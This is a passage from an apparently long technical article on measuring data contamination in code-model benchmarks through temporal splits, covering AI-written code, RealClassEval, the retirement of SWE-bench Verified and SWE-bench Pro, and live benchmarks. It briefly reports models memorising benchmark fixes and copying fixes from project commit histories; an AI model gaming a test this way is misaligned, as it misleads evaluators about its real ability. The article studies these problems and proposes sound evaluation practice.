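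Cao and colleagues also cite StarCoder's average perplexity, which was 3.37 on Code-2023, the lowest for any set of code in the study. They argue that better scores would naturally follow from lower perplexity. But StarCoder's perplexity was highest, at 5.17, on the functions from CoderEval, and it completed 40.9% of those, more than in any annual cohort. Perplexity is measured over the whole function, while the score depends only on the last line.

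People may also have written code that looks predictable. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran detectors of AI-written code on eight active projects, covering the four years to October 2025. The share of code that the detectors flagged as probably AI-written fell, even though programmers were using AI more. Much of the flagged code was in test cases, and many of the files containing it had near-copies in the same project. The detectors may therefore have been responding partly to repetitive code that people wrote.

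Even if AI-written code raised the scores, Cao and colleagues would be wrong to call this contamination, because the code would resemble the models' training data in style without being part of it. It would count as contamination only if the AI assistant that wrote it had reproduced code from before the cutoff, such as a memorised function.

### AI-written code in newer cohorts

AI-written code probably matters more in temporal splits made now than in those made in 2023. Recent estimates of its share vary widely because they count different things. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counts commits that credit an AI tool, across 5,682 repositories of widely used packages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts pull requests with traces of AI use in about 1,150 repositories. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* looked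 for signs of coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks themselves) in 1,805 of the newest public pull requests.

| What the estimate counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US Python functions that a classifier attributes to AI (Daniotti and colleagues) | End of 2024 | 29% |
| New Python repositories with a commit message that names an AI tool (Tamura and Tsugawa) | September 2025 | 4.0% |
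| Commits that disclose AI use (*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*) | First half of 2026 | 4.1% |
| Pull requests with traces of AI use (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*) | April–June 2026 | 17.2% |
| Newest public pull requests with signs of an agent (Amplifying) | November 2026 | 21% |

All but the first of these estimates rely on visible traces, so they miss programmers who use AI without leaving any. The disclosure rate rose from 0.48% of commits in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Some of that increase may come from tools that add a credit automatically rather than from greater use.

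For a temporal split, the important figure is the difference in the share of AI-written code between the older and newer sets. Suppose AI wrote none of the older functions and 30% of the newer ones, and a model scores 10 points higher on AI-written functions than on others. This alone would raise its score on the newer code by three points, turning a six-point drop into a three-point one.

Code has also become more uniform in style. Tamura and Tsugawa described each repository's naming habits with 27 numbers, such as the average length of its function names and the proportion written in `snake_case`. They scaled the numbers to a common range and measured the distance between every pair of repositories created in the same quarter. For Python, the average distance had been fairly stable for much of the time before 2023, then fell about 20%, from 1.389 in early 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter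 of 2025. The other five languages also became more uniform in their latest cohorts, though JavaScript's average distance had fallen and recovered once before.

They also compared repositories created in September 2025 that had a commit message mentioning ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek with those that had none. The Python repositories with such a message had longer function names on average (16.0 characters, compared with 13.7 in the others) and used `snake_case`, already the usual style in Python, for 80% of function names, compared with 73%. In Java, where `camelCase` is usual, the repositories that mentioned these tools used more `camelCase`. AI tools may therefore be reinforcing each language's existing conventions.

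Tamura and Tsugawa do not claim that AI caused these changes. A commit message may mention ChatGPT because the program connects to it, and programmers who mention AI may differ from others in many ways. Whatever the cause, if newer names are more conventional, they should be easier for a model to predict, especially when it must restore a line exactly. But this is unlikely to explain much of the rise that Cao and colleagues found, because the newest functions in their study date from 2023, and the 20% fall in Python happened between early 2023 and late 2025.

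### Popular projects, copied code and easy last lines

The way Cao and colleagues collected the code suggests simpler explanations. They required at least 50 stars only for repositories created after March 2022, and this minimum was hardest for the newest projects to meet. If popular projects contain more conventional code, the minimum would raise scores on the newer code, most of all on code from after October 2023, where scores were in fact high.

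The scores for 2022 fit less well. Seven of the eight models did worse on Code-2022 than on Code-2021, even though the minimum applied to projects from nine months of 2022. However, the other three months came from a much larger, unfiltered collection, which may have supplied a large share of the functions. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to greater complexity, but that is doubtful because Code-2023 was even more complex and most models did better on it.

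Copied code could have a similar effect, since a model may have trained on the original. Cao and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause, arguing that programmers have always copied code and that perplexity was stable from Code-2018 to Code-2021. But StarCoder could have trained on the code from those years, so copying would have made little difference to its perplexity. It is therefore quite possible that copied code increased in 2023, particularly if Cao and colleagues did not remove duplicates from the newer functions.

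The last lines may also have been easier, perhaps because more of them were print statements, which the models did not have to match exactly. For example, if a model gets 90% of functions that end in a print statement right and 30% of the others, its score will rise from 33% to 37% when the share of functions ending in a print statement rises from 5% to 12%. The paper compares the length and complexity of the functions from each year but not the kinds of line they end with.

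Small differences in the surrounding code can also affect scores. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues added two decorators, which are short labels placed above a function, to measure its running time and memory use. The decorators did not change what the function did or the line the model had to restore, but every model's score on Code-2021 fell, by between 1.9 points for ChatGLM2 and 15.9 for WizardCoder. The decorators may have disrupted recall or distracted the models. Either way, a change in coding habits could shift scores by more than most of the differences between years.

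The star minimum seems the most likely of these explanations, because the paper documents it and it would favour the newest code most. Sorting the existing results by the type of last line would show whether easier endings also contributed.

### Python classes before and after March 2025

Rahman and colleagues also found no drop on newer classes in RealClassEval, their set of 400 older and newer Python classes. The seven models passed 25% to 34% of the tests on RealClassEval, compared with 84% to 89% on ClassEval, a set of 100 classes that researchers wrote for testing models.

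The table gives the drop from older to newer classes in percentage points. A negative figure means the model did better on newer classes. The middle column weights every class equally. The last column weights every test equally, so classes with more tests have more influence.

| Model | Drop per class (95% interval) | Drop over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 4.6 (−4.3 to 13.7) | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.1 (−9.5 to 7.6) | 1.6 |
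| GPT-5 | −4.2 (−12.3 to 3.6) | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.6 (−12.9 to 3.8) | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | −6.1 (−14.4 to 2.8) | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | −6.3 (−14.0 to 2.1) | −0.7 |
| GPT-OSS | −9.1 (−17.5 to −0.5) | −3.9 |

Six of the seven models did better on the newer classes when each class counted equally, but only three did when each test counted equally. It is therefore unclear whether several of the models do better on newer or older classes. Only GPT-OSS had a significant difference on either measure, and it did better on the newer classes.

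Rahman and colleagues call even that difference negligible. They base this on Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen older class scores higher than a newer one, minus the chance of the reverse. It was −0.125 for GPT-OSS, and they treat absolute values below 0.147 as negligible. But a nine-point difference is large when the scores are around 30%.

With intervals this wide, a real drop would need to be about 12 points to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. The paper reports statistical power of over 97%, but that figure probably applies to larger differences, such as the roughly 50-point gap between ClassEval and the real classes.

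The two halves also differ in ways that could hide a drop. The newer classes were much longer, but they also had more documentation, and full documentation sometimes raised scores by one to three points. Both halves came from projects with at least 10 stars and 50 commits, which is a much stricter requirement for a project created after March 2025 than for one created several years earlier. Together, the filters kept 22% of the older candidate projects but only 2% of the newer ones.

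The tests may not have been equally demanding either. Wrong results, as opposed to crashes from problems such as a missing attribute, made up 5% of errors on older classes and 18% on newer ones. Models can therefore get similar overall scores on both sets while failing in different ways.

The labels "seen" and "unseen" are also uncertain. A model that trained on CodeSearchNet, the source of the older classes, would have seen only their separate functions unless it also trained on the original repositories. Of the seven models, only Codestral and Qwen 2.5 Coder came out before April 2025. For the other five, three of which came out as late as August 2025, the newer classes count as unseen only if the stated cutoffs cover all stages of training.

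### What a missing drop supports

Even when a result shows no significant drop, its interval can limit how large the drop might be. For GPT-4.1, the interval in the table makes a drop of more than about two points unlikely on this task, if the two sets are equally hard. Codestral's interval includes drops of up to almost 14 points. Reporting only that neither result was significant would hide this difference.

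If the interval is narrow and the sets are comparable, a tester can reasonably conclude that exposure did not raise the score on the older code by much on that task. The older code may still have been in the training data, as *Test of Time* showed for scientific papers.

A model's score can also fail to drop on newer code because two effects cancel out. Suppose a model scores 40% on both older and newer code, while a control model that has seen neither scores 25% on the older code and 31% on the newer. The newer code is about six points easier, so the first model should have gained about six points too. Its flat score suggests that exposure to the older code had raised its score there by about six points.

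This comparison is hard to make with RealClassEval. Its older classes come from CodeSearchNet, which was released in 2019, before any code model could write whole classes, so every model suitable as a control could have trained on them. If the older classes came from 2024 instead, a model whose training ended in 2023 could serve as the control.

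## Repeating the test as models and code change

Code that is new to one model may be in the next model's training data, so every post-cutoff test set eventually expires. An expired set can mislead testers about techniques for improving generated code, as well as about the models. *Beyond Passing Tests* compared ten such techniques. On the two models that scored highest without them, almost every technique lowered the score on HumanEval+, an extended version of the old HumanEval test, in one case by 9.9 points. On contest problems from after the models' cutoffs, no technique changed the score by more than the margin of error. One possible reason is that the techniques steered the models away from memorised answers.

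Annual cohorts come too late to test the newest models. For a model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026, only five months of newer code exist in early December. A full year of it will not exist until July 2027, or until the end of September if each repository must first be 90 days old. By then, the developer will probably have released a successor.

### Yearly, quarterly or monthly cohorts

Shorter cohorts are ready sooner but contain fewer tasks. The smaller size matters little for single-function tasks. Cao and colleagues found about 750 suitable Python repositories a month, so taking one function from each would give a large enough sample. Bug-fixing tasks are much scarcer because each one needs a bug report, a fix, tests and a working copy of the project. The table assumes 50 usable tasks a month and scores near 50%.

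| Cohort | Tasks | Margin on one score | Margin on the drop between two such cohorts | Time to fill the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 50 | ±14 points | ±20 points | 1 month |
| Quarter | 150 | ±8 points | ±11 points | 3 months |
| Year | 600 | ±4 points | ±6 points | 12 months |

A real drop would have to be about 28 points between two monthly cohorts, or 16 points between two quarterly ones, to have an 80% chance of being significant. Comparing one new quarter with a larger set of 600 older tasks reduces the margin slightly, from 11 points to 9.

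For bug-fixing tasks, grouping by quarter is usually the best compromise between early and precise results. If each task has an exact date, the same tasks can be used for an early monthly figure and later for a more precise quarterly or yearly one.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers checked its 500 tasks by hand. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because models had trained on some of the tasks and many of the tests rejected correct solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

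To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced details of some tasks, but OpenAI does not say how many. Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of contamination than others. Gemini returned the exact fix when given only a task's identifier. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, but the fix had deleted those lines, so Claude could have learned them from any copy of the library from before the fix.

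OpenAI checked the tests for 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole set, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. In one flawed task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

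Flaws like this make memorisation more useful, because a model that has memorised the original fix can also reproduce the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an unmentioned parameter, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had passed 485 of the 500 tasks (97.00%), according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page. OpenAI had identified flaws in 82 tasks, and the model failed only 15 overall, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Either it had memorized or guessed the hidden requirements, or the flaws were less serious than OpenAI thought. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

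### Unseen tasks can still be bad tasks

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When OpenAI had questioned models about its tasks, they recalled much less, and none reproduced a complete fix. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken.

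An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken (27.4% of the full set). Engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

Some tests required details that the description left out, and some descriptions implied the wrong behaviour. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix would pass. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

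Broken tasks can create a post-cutoff drop if they are more common in the newer set. Suppose a model solves 60% of sound tasks from any period and none of the broken ones. Engineers have checked the older set, and 5% of its tasks are broken. A program collected the newer set, and 30% of its tasks are broken. The model scores 57% on the older set and 42% on the newer one, a 15-point drop that exposure did not cause.

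### How current benchmarks renew themselves

Some benchmarks add new tasks regularly. Live-kBench does this weekly for Linux crashes, while SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live cover a wide range of GitHub projects.

The technology company Nebius runs SWE-rebench. Its software looks for GitHub issues with a matching fix, builds a working copy of each project and filters out poor tasks. Nebius then runs every model five times with the same agent software. The leaderboard marks a score as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model's release.

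The monthly rounds were small, with 57 tasks from 46 repositories for February 2026. By late June, the leaderboard set had grown to 860 Python tasks (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench-leaderboard*), and the project had begun releasing larger batches, starting with 110 Python tasks for March to May (AI-Radar, *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*). Going from 57 tasks to 110 reduces the margin of error on a score from about 13 points to 9, but a longer window is more likely to include tasks older than the newest models.

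Newer rounds also cover more languages. *SWE-rebench-07-2026* (Badertdinov, 2026) contains 111 hard tasks from the July snapshot in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript. With 20 to 25 tasks per language, the margin of error for a single language is at least 20 points.

SWE-bench-Live began because the original SWE-bench and its variants had not changed since their release (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-bench Goes Live!*). It grew from 1,319 tasks in May 2025 to 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories in June (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). In September 2025, the developers announced that they would add 50 checked Python tasks a month to the full set but freeze two smaller sets (Microsoft, *SWE-bench-Live* project page). By March 2026, they had also released a set for several languages and one for Windows.

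The frozen sets keep costs down and allow comparisons between models, but they go out of date like any other fixed test. When Microsoft published results for Claude 4.5 in December 2025, it warned that the model might have seen the answers because its knowledge cutoff was July 2025.

Tasks can also stop working, for example if a test needs a file that is no longer online. Microsoft recommends running the original fix three times before each evaluation and leaving out any task where that fix fails. Two testers may therefore use slightly different tasks under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results, for instance, cover only the 484 tasks that work on its computers.

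Automatically updating a benchmark supplies recent tasks, but it does not ensure that the tasks are sound or that their code is new. SWE-rebench warns that some of its tasks may be unsolvable. Each batch therefore needs an audit and a search for old code with a tool such as BenchChecker.

### Three meanings of change over time

A claim that scores "changed over time" can answer three different questions.

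| Question | What stays the same | What changes | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a model score differently on code from different years? | Model and set-up | Date of the code | Exposure, harder code, new libraries |
| Do newer models score higher on the same code? | Code and set-up | Model | Newer models may have trained on the code |
| Has a hosted model changed under the same name? | Code, set-up and model name | Date of the test | Chance, or a change in the tools around the model |

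A temporal split only compares a model's performance on code from different years. To find out whether a hosted model has changed, the tester must repeat the same tasks. Suppose a model attempts 384 functions in June and again in December. In December it passes 20 that it failed in June and fails 44 that it passed. Its score falls by 24 functions, or 6.3 points. The margin of error for this change is only ±4 points because the other 320 results stayed the same, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

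A product can change even more while keeping the same name. In SWE-rebench's January 2026 round, the coding agent Junie ran mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For February, SWE-rebench reran it with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model. A rise in Junie's score between the two rounds would therefore not show that either model had improved. Some developers offer dated model versions, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, which make unannounced changes less likely.

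### What a grid of models and years cannot separate

Testing several models on code from several years cannot answer all of these questions at once, because the score may depend on the date of the code, the model's cutoff and the distance between them, and any two of these determine the third. In the invented grid below, the number in brackets is the distance in years from the cutoff year to the code year.

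| | Code from 2024 | Code from 2025 | Code from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, cutoff end of 2023 | 50% (+1) | 47% (+2) | 44% (+3) |
| Model B, cutoff end of 2024 | 55% (0) | 52% (+1) | 49% (+2) |
| Model C, cutoff end of 2025 | 60% (−1) | 57% (0) | 54% (+1) |

At least three explanations fit every score exactly. The figures are in percentage points per year.

| Explanation | Later code | Later cutoff | Greater distance |
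|---|---|---|---|
| Code is getting harder | −3 | +5 | 0 |
| Models do worse further from their cutoff | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| Code is getting easier, and models are not improving | +2 | 0 | −5 |

For example, suppose Model B scores five points higher than Model A on code from 2025. Model B may be better at programming, or it may be no better and have gained the five points because its training data ended a year closer to the code. Testing more models on code from more years would not separate these explanations if all the trends were steady. Demographers have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, year of birth and current year.

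A sudden change is easier to identify than a steady trend. Suppose exposure adds eight points to a model's score on any code from before its cutoff. Model B's score on 2024 code becomes 63%, so it drops 11 points between 2024 and 2025, while Model A's drops three. Subtracting Model A's drop from Model B's cancels the steady trends, whatever their cause, and leaves the eight points. A control model can therefore help detect exposure if nothing else changes suddenly at the cutoff, but it cannot show whether code is getting harder.

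Researchers can study the effect of the time gap between training and test data by training otherwise identical models on data from different years. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) did this with web text in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, training a small model for each year and testing every model on every year. They measured each model's loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year to correct for some years' text being harder to predict.

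The remaining loss grew with the time between the training text and the test text, whichever was older, and a steady trend could not cause that. The loss grew faster when the training text was older. This difference is harder to interpret, because it would also appear if later web text were better training data.

### How quickly old scores go out of date

Thomas and colleagues also measured how well a model's score on older problems predicts its score on newer ones. They used LiveCodeBench's public results for 28 models on 1,055 contest problems from May 2023 to April 2025. They predicted a model's score for a given month from its score on problems from one month earlier, then from two months earlier, and so on up to twelve.

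The average error rose from 8.2 percentage points at a lag of one month to 18.7 at twelve months. This average gives equal weight to each of 20 families of related models.

Much of the one-month error could be chance. There were only about 44 problems a month, and for a model that solves half of them, chance would produce an average error of around eight points. Chance would not explain why the error rises with age, because the twelve-month error was still about eight points higher than the one-month error when Thomas and colleagues used 32 problems from every month.

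A model's score on year-old problems is therefore a poor estimate of its score on current ones. The results do not show whether exposure, difficulty or a changing mix of contest sites explains the difference.

A related comparison suggests that exposure is not the only cause. Predictions based on the latest month had 45% less error than predictions based on the average of all earlier months, and still had 39% less when Thomas and colleagues used only problems from after each model's cutoff. But they did not repeat the one-to-twelve-month comparison with only those problems, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 8.2 to 18.7 points comes from exposure.

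Old scores may still rank models correctly if all the models' scores move together. On 12 datasets outside programming, predicting from only the latest month reduced the error but did not help pick the best model, because much of the error was common to all models. But rankings can also become outdated. On a test of sorting scientific papers by subject, the average of past years favoured Llama 3.1 70B for all 11 predicted years, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on did best in ten of them.

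### Comparing models tested in different windows

SWE-rebench's first two rounds of 2026 show how a direct comparison can mislead. The January scores are from AI-Radar and SWE-rebench, and the February scores are from SWE-rebench.

| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | 13.4 |
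| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | 13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | 14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | 15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 20.6 |

Comparing GLM-5's February score with Claude Opus 4.6's January score would put GLM-5 ahead by 11 points, although Claude led in both months. The two Kimi models switched order between the two months.

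In February, SWE-rebench used a new method as well as new tasks. It had removed a worked example from the instructions, dropped an 80-step limit and, for some tasks, supplied the names of functions that the tests call. The score for Claude Code, which runs Opus 4.6 with its own agent software, rose by only 5.5 points, from 52.9% to 58.4%. This suggests that the new method accounts for part of the larger rises.

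Models tested in both rounds allow only a rough comparison between the rounds' scores. Their scores rose by 16 points on average, so a model that scored 45% in January might have scored about 61% in February. Using the smallest and largest rises instead, the estimate ranges from 58% to 66%, which is too wide to rank models a few points apart.

The following rules make such comparisons safer:

1. Rank models on tasks that all of them attempted and none could have trained on, if there are enough.
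2. If there are not, rerun several older models on the new tasks, and compare how far each new model is ahead of them. Choose older models whose cutoffs precede both windows.
3. Keep the instructions, tools, step limit and number of attempts the same. If the method has to change, run the old and new methods once on the same tasks to measure the effect.
4. Calculate the margin of error from the number of tasks as well as from repeated runs. SWE-rebench gives Claude Opus 4.6's February score a standard error of 0.66 points, which reflects only the variation between runs. With 57 tasks, the margin is about ±12 points.
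5. Check that the original fixes still pass, and publish the list of tasks that counted towards the score.
6. Audit every batch to the same standard. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that no leaderboard should appear without a record of audit results, hidden test requirements and checks for leaked answers. He also asks for a second score on any cleaner subset.
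7. Give the exact model version, its cutoff, the dates of the tasks and the date of the test. Report scores on expired tasks separately, and use them only to follow trends.
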